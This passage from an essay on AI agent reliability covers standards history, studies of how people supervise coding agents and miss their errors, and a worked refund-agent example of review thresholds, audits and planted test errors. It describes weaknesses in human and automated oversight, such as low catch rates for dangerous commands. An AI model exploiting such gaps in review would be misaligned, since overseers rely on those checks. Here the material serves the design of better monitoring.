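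Cambini, Fumagalli and Rondi, in *Incentives to Quality and Investment*, studied 115 zones of Italy's largest electricity distributor from 2004 to 2009. Penalties led to more investment, especially in the quarter of zones with the worst service. Rewards had an effect only in the best quarter, and neither made a difference in average zones. They also found that more spending reduced interruptions. Every zone was subject to the penalties and rewards, so the study can't show what would have happened without them. The worst zones also had the most room to improve and might have received more investment anyway. Still, the results suggest that a numerical target works better when missing it costs the company money.

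### What could carry over to AI agents

AI agents come from competing companies, and often no single company controls the whole product. One company may develop the model, another build the agent and a third connect it to a database. A company that builds an agent, runs it and pays for its mistakes would have incentives similar to Bell's, but few agents work this way.

Governments are unlikely to provide agents as a free public service like GPS. It would cost them much less to pay someone to measure how well agents perform, as the US Space Force pays the University of Texas to audit GPS. Companies can also add spare capacity cheaply by running a second copy of an agent at any time. But copies share the same faults, so a second one adds much less protection than a second telephone cable.

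The other two advantages are partly a matter of choice. A company can limit an agent to a narrow job, such as ordering household supplies, and can keep the same version for a year while it counts failures. But it would give up the flexibility and rapid improvement that make agents attractive, so most companies will probably accept these limits only where mistakes are expensive.

Hair dryers were an unusually easy case. Falvey and colleagues describe a mature industry with few new entrants and little innovation, in which three companies made 92 percent of sales. The dryers had one well-understood hazard with a known remedy. AI agents as a whole are very different, but engineers know how to prevent some of their failures, such as deleting a live database that has no backup or placing the same order twice after a lost connection. A standard that required protections against these failures could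 help long before anyone can set a general failure limit.

### Will agents take decades too?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to spread slowly. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganize work around it. In their 2026 essay with Stephan Rabanser, they suggest that unreliability may be one reason AI hasn't changed the job market as quickly as some people predicted. Rabanser and colleagues see reliability as a problem to solve while turning a model into a product. Organizations then still have to adapt to the product.

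Others have found that AI keeps improving faster than they expected. Ajeya Cotra of METR titled a March 2026 essay *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. If agents can write, run and grade tests, engineers may not need decades to make agents reliable.

Some of this is already happening. Bell's engineers needed a trial telephone exchange to study 50,000 deliberate faults, whereas one researcher in 2026 ran experiments on about 20,000 agents. Improvements can also spread much faster, though so can faulty updates. People took years to replace their unsafe hair dryers, but a supplier can update every copy of an agent in a day.

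Marking the results is harder to speed up. Suppose a company runs an agent 300,000 times to show that it fails less than once in 100,000 tasks, and uses an AI model to mark the runs. If the model marks 1 in 1,000 correct runs as failures, people have to review about 300 false alarms, which is manageable. But if it misses half of the real failures, a test with no detected failures shows only that the agent fails less than once in 50,000 tasks. The company could estimate how many failures the model misses by planting known mistakes, but it can plant only the kinds of mistakes that somebody has thought of.

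Rabanser and colleagues leave open whether general improvements in AI will make agents reliable in every respect or whether each weakness will need separate, painstaking work. The answer may differ by job. An agent that orders household supplies only has to meet a modest limit, so faster progress could soon make it safe to ignore. Preventing rare, serious failures will probably take longer, because some of them depend on conditions that nobody thinks to test. Laws can also take years, as the American grid rules did after the 2003 blackout.

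### The risk of standardizing too early

A standard that comes too early can lock in a poor design. Macey, Welton and Wiseman argue in *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* (2025) that outdated grid standards entrench older technology. Spain's voltage rules, for example, were written in 2000 for a grid of conventional power stations and were still in force at the time of the 2025 blackout. A standard for AI agents written in 2026 might likewise assume that a person approves every important step, or rely on a fixed set of test tasks that developers then learn to pass.

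Standards bodies can correct their mistakes, but it can take years. The first mandatory rule on trees near power lines took its minimum distances from a standard for people working on live lines. Later versions calculated the distances from a formula that assumed how well the air between a line and a tree resists a spark. Regulators approved the formula on condition that NERC test that assumption. *Flashover Tests Verify Minimum Clearances* (T&D World, 2016) reports that in 12 of 20 tests the air gap was weaker than the formula assumed. The weakest gaps were above trees with broad, flat tops, a shape that often results from repeated pruning under the lines. NERC then increased the distances, though they remained shorter than in the first version. The correction came about nine years after the first rule took effect, which would be far too slow for AI agents.

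Standards can also specify a result and leave the design open. The hair dryer standard required protection in water but let manufacturers choose between several devices and put the device in either the plug or the dryer. A limit on wrong orders would similarly apply to any agent, whichever model it used.

Waiting to set a standard also has risks. When a universal socket design finally appeared, almost every country kept the sockets it already had. For AI agents, this is a stronger reason to agree early on how they identify themselves and prove their permissions than on how reliable they must be, because many companies have to handle identity and permissions in the same way, while the reliability required can vary from job to job.

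## Deciding how closely to watch an agent today

A company that starts using an AI agent today has no published failure limit for it, so the company has to decide for itself how much of the agent's work people should check. Usage data show that people approve fewer actions one by one as they gain experience with an agent. Experiments show that people also miss many of the errors in the work they do check.

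### How people supervise agents

Most of the usage data come from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, which at the time asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20 percent of the time, compared with over 40 percent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, versus 5 percent for new users.

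Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step and intervene when something goes wrong. That can work for visible errors, but users are unlikely to interrupt an agent over a mistake that looks like good work. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start, so experience may not fully explain why they approve fewer steps.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) studied almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers recorded and agreed to share. In February 2026, agents wrote virtually all of the final code in under 20 percent of sessions, and within eight months they did so in over 50 percent. Users kept 65 percent of the agent's code in the sessions where agents wrote virtually all of it, and 56 percent when they wrote part of the code themselves. But the code written almost entirely by agents introduced about 3.2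 times as many security weaknesses per line as the jointly written code. This suggests that users kept more of it because they checked it less closely, though Baumann and colleagues can't rule out that it suited their needs better.

Companies in other fields also depend heavily on human checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 agent systems in 26 fields, in which 74 percent relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

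### How many errors people catch

Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6 percent of these commands overall, about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

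An automated checker blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers caught only six commands that it missed, so using both would have blocked 89.6 percent. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was making the checker the default. The testers had none of their own files at risk, and people protecting their own work might be more careful.

Psychologists found a similar problem decades earlier. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues had 24 adults steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system monitored four gauges. In each ten-minute period, the system missed either 2 or 7 of 16 malfunctions, which the participants had to catch. When the system's reliability alternated between the two levels, people caught more than 80 percent of the missed malfunctions after the first 40 minutes. They caught far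 fewer when it stayed constant at either level. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that this difference disappeared when people had only the gauges to watch. Someone who reviews an agent's work between other tasks may therefore miss errors that a full-time reviewer would catch.

People also miss more errors when errors are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which people searched images for a target. Making the target rare raised the share they missed from 10 percent to between 30 and 40 percent. Reviewing refund requests is a different task, but errors there may be even rarer.

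In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested silent failures by giving 36 people six programming tasks each to do with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error but passed the automatic checks. Participants fixed 28 percent of these errors in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after seeing their earlier results. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of the cases where they missed an error.

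Nearly all of them had made some additional check, but it was often one that couldn't reveal the error, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have exposed this, because the balance should have been zero. People who fixed an error averaged 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who didn't.

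A better display may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate.

### A refund agent

Suppose a company's agent issues 1,000 refunds a day, and 0.5 percent of them, or five a day, go to customers who aren't entitled to them. Each error costs the company the full refund, L. A review costs $1 and catches 80 percent of errors. By the checking inequality, a review is worthwhile only when 0.005 × 0.8 × L is more than $1, which is true for refunds above $250.

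Suppose also that 900 of the refunds are for $40 and 100 are for $400, with errors equally common in both groups.

| Policy | Reviews per day | Losses from errors per day | Total cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | $0 | $380 | $380 |
| Review everything | $1,000 | $76 | $1,076 |
| Review only the $400 refunds | $100 | $220 | $320 |

Reviewing everything costs almost three times as much as reviewing nothing. Under the cheapest policy, the company accepts every error in the $40 refunds.

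The threshold is the cost of a review divided by the error rate and by the share of errors that reviewers catch, so it rises when either the error rate or that share falls.

| Situation | Review refunds above |
|---|---|
| Original assumptions | $250 |
| Error rate doubles to 1 percent | $125 |
| Reviewers catch 40 percent of errors | $500 |
| Reviewers catch 13.6 percent, like Anthropic's testers | About $1,470 |
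| Four of the five daily errors fall in a recognizable tenth of refunds | About $31 in that tenth, $1,125 in the rest |

Careless reviewers raise the threshold for review because they catch fewer errors, even though each error does as much harm as before. If they catch only 13.6 percent of errors, reviewing the $400 refunds costs $100 a day and saves $27. The company would do better to stop those reviews and find a better check, such as software that compares each refund with the original payment.

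Clustering helps if the company can recognize the risky cases in advance. If most errors involve orders paid for partly with gift cards, for example, reviewers can concentrate on those orders and ignore most of the others.

Errors can also cluster in time. Suppose a faulty update causes 150 errors in one day and the agent makes none for the rest of the month. The monthly average is still five a day, but no fixed threshold works well. Reviews would find nothing on 29 days, while on the bad day they would be worthwhile for any refund above about $8. The company should pause the agent as soon as reviewers notice the pattern. With 15 percent of refunds wrong that day, 25 random reviews would have a 96 percent chance of catching at least one error.

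### Defining and measuring harmful errors

Before calculating a threshold, the company has to decide which errors count as harmful. Paying the wrong person clearly does. Refusing a valid refund should too, although the customer bears that loss and it won't appear in the company's payment records.

The definition may be too vague for people to apply consistently. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers judged which of 125 agent actions were risky. Their agreement scored 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A company can check for this problem by having two people label the same cases separately. If they disagree on 2 percent of refunds, the company can't reliably measure an error rate of 0.5 percent.

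The next step is to measure the error rate on the company's own cases, since benchmark scores come from other tasks. The agent can propose refunds for a few weeks while employees make the decisions. If it gets 10 of 2,000 wrong, the best estimate is 0.5 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.92 percent, so the review threshold could be anywhere from about $136 to $520. Errors can also be more common in live work than in the trial if the trial misses a busy season or a type of customer.

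The trial should also show how much work people will have to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. For both to reach 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's.

### Reversibility and the review threshold

The company then separates actions it can reverse from those it can't. It can cancel store credit that a customer hasn't spent, but it may never recover a bank transfer. If it recovers 60 percent of the money it wrongly pays out, each error costs 40 percent of the refund on average, and the threshold rises from $250 to $625. Holding payments for a day would let the company reverse more of them.

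People often overestimate how much they can undo. The company can check its own estimate by trying to recover a sample of wrong payments and recording how much money comes back. In its usage study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of the actions agents took through its interface for other companies' software were irreversible. Its model Claude classified the actions without seeing everything that happened afterwards. A refund agent moves money all day, so a much larger share of its actions would be irreversible.

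With these figures, the company can set the threshold. Customers may learn what it is, so a cluster of claims for $249 would be a warning sign. Reviewers may also start approving everything. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends tracking how long approvals take and how often reviewers change or reject a proposal. It also describes testing reviewers with deliberately wrong proposals, which the software blocks before any money moves. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 66 and 90 percent.

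Airports already do this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage, and screeners who miss too many get more training. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that planted targets can also help people detect real ones, but mainly those that resemble the planted ones, so the company should plant several kinds of wrong refund. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known cases was no better than having two people check each scan. For the refund agent, a second reviewer who catches 80 percent of what the first missed would be worthwhile only for refunds above $1,250.

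*Oversight Has a Capacity* points out that lowering the threshold for sending cases to human reviewers can make a policy less safe, because every additional case uses up some of a reviewer's attention.

### Auditing a random sample

Reviewers see only the refunds above the threshold, so the company also needs to audit a random sample of all refund decisions, including refusals and refunds that reviewers have already approved.

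Suppose the company wants to notice if the error rate doubles from 0.5 to 1 percent. In 1,800 audited refunds, it would expect 9 errors at the old rate and 18 at the new one. If it investigates whenever it finds 15 or more, it will notice the doubling about 79 percent of the time. When nothing has changed, it will raise a false alarm about 4 percent of the time. These figures assume that auditors find every error. If they find only 80 percent, the company would have to audit about 2,250 refunds to get the same results.

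A careful audit takes longer than a $1 review, and at $5 each, 1,800 audits cost $9,000. If the company reviews only its $400 refunds, a doubled error rate costs it an extra $220 a day, or $6,600 a month. The doubling wouldn't change which refunds it reviews, because $40 is below both the old and new thresholds. The company could reasonably decide to look only for larger changes. If three errors trigger an investigation, 100 audits would detect a tenfold increase in the error rate about 88 percent of the time.

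The company should draw its sample every day, because a monthly sample taken on one day could miss a faulty update. Pan and colleagues warn that failures in service tend to cluster. When they do, error counts vary more than this calculation assumes, which makes false alarms more common.

An audit can also fail because the auditors repeat the agent's mistake, for example by reading the same outdated refund policy. Customer complaints about refunds that passed the audit would reveal this.

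### Changing the model and assigning losses

The company should test each new version of the model before using it, and again after changing the agent's instructions or tools. It can save 1,800 past refunds with known correct decisions and run the new version on them in a few hours. It should replace some of these cases regularly, because a fixed set won't include new kinds of claims. The supplier may change the model without announcing it, but if the company records the version or date with every refund, the change may show up as a sudden rise in errors. Reviewers also need new planted errors, because a new model may make mistakes they haven't learned to recognize.

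Finally, the company should settle in writing who pays for the agent's errors. It can treat five errors a day as a normal cost, but a faulty update that causes 150 in a day would cost about $11,400 at the average refund of $76. The supplier's contract may cap its liability or cover only outages. To find out before its first claim, the company can describe a past error to the supplier and ask for written confirmation of who would have paid.

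### What users of electricity and GPS never have to do

Households and drivers skip most of these steps because institutions have already taken them.

| Step | Electricity | GPS |
|---|---|---|
| Define a harmful error | Standards bodies and the wiring code | The Department of Defense's performance standard |
| Measure the error rate | Utilities, using the IEEE's definitions | The University of Texas and the FAA |
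| Audit the results | State regulators and electrical inspectors | The same two bodies, which publish their findings |
| Retest after changes | UL and its factory inspectors | The FAA, for major changes to aircraft receivers |
| Decide who bears losses | Tariffs, legislation and courts | Federal law, which rarely makes the government pay |

Users may still bear the loss, but they don't have to negotiate over it. Users who could lose an unusually large amount still face the other two steps: separating reversible from irreversible harm and deciding how much protection to buy. A hospital buys a generator and a trading floor buys a precise clock, while most households and drivers buy neither.
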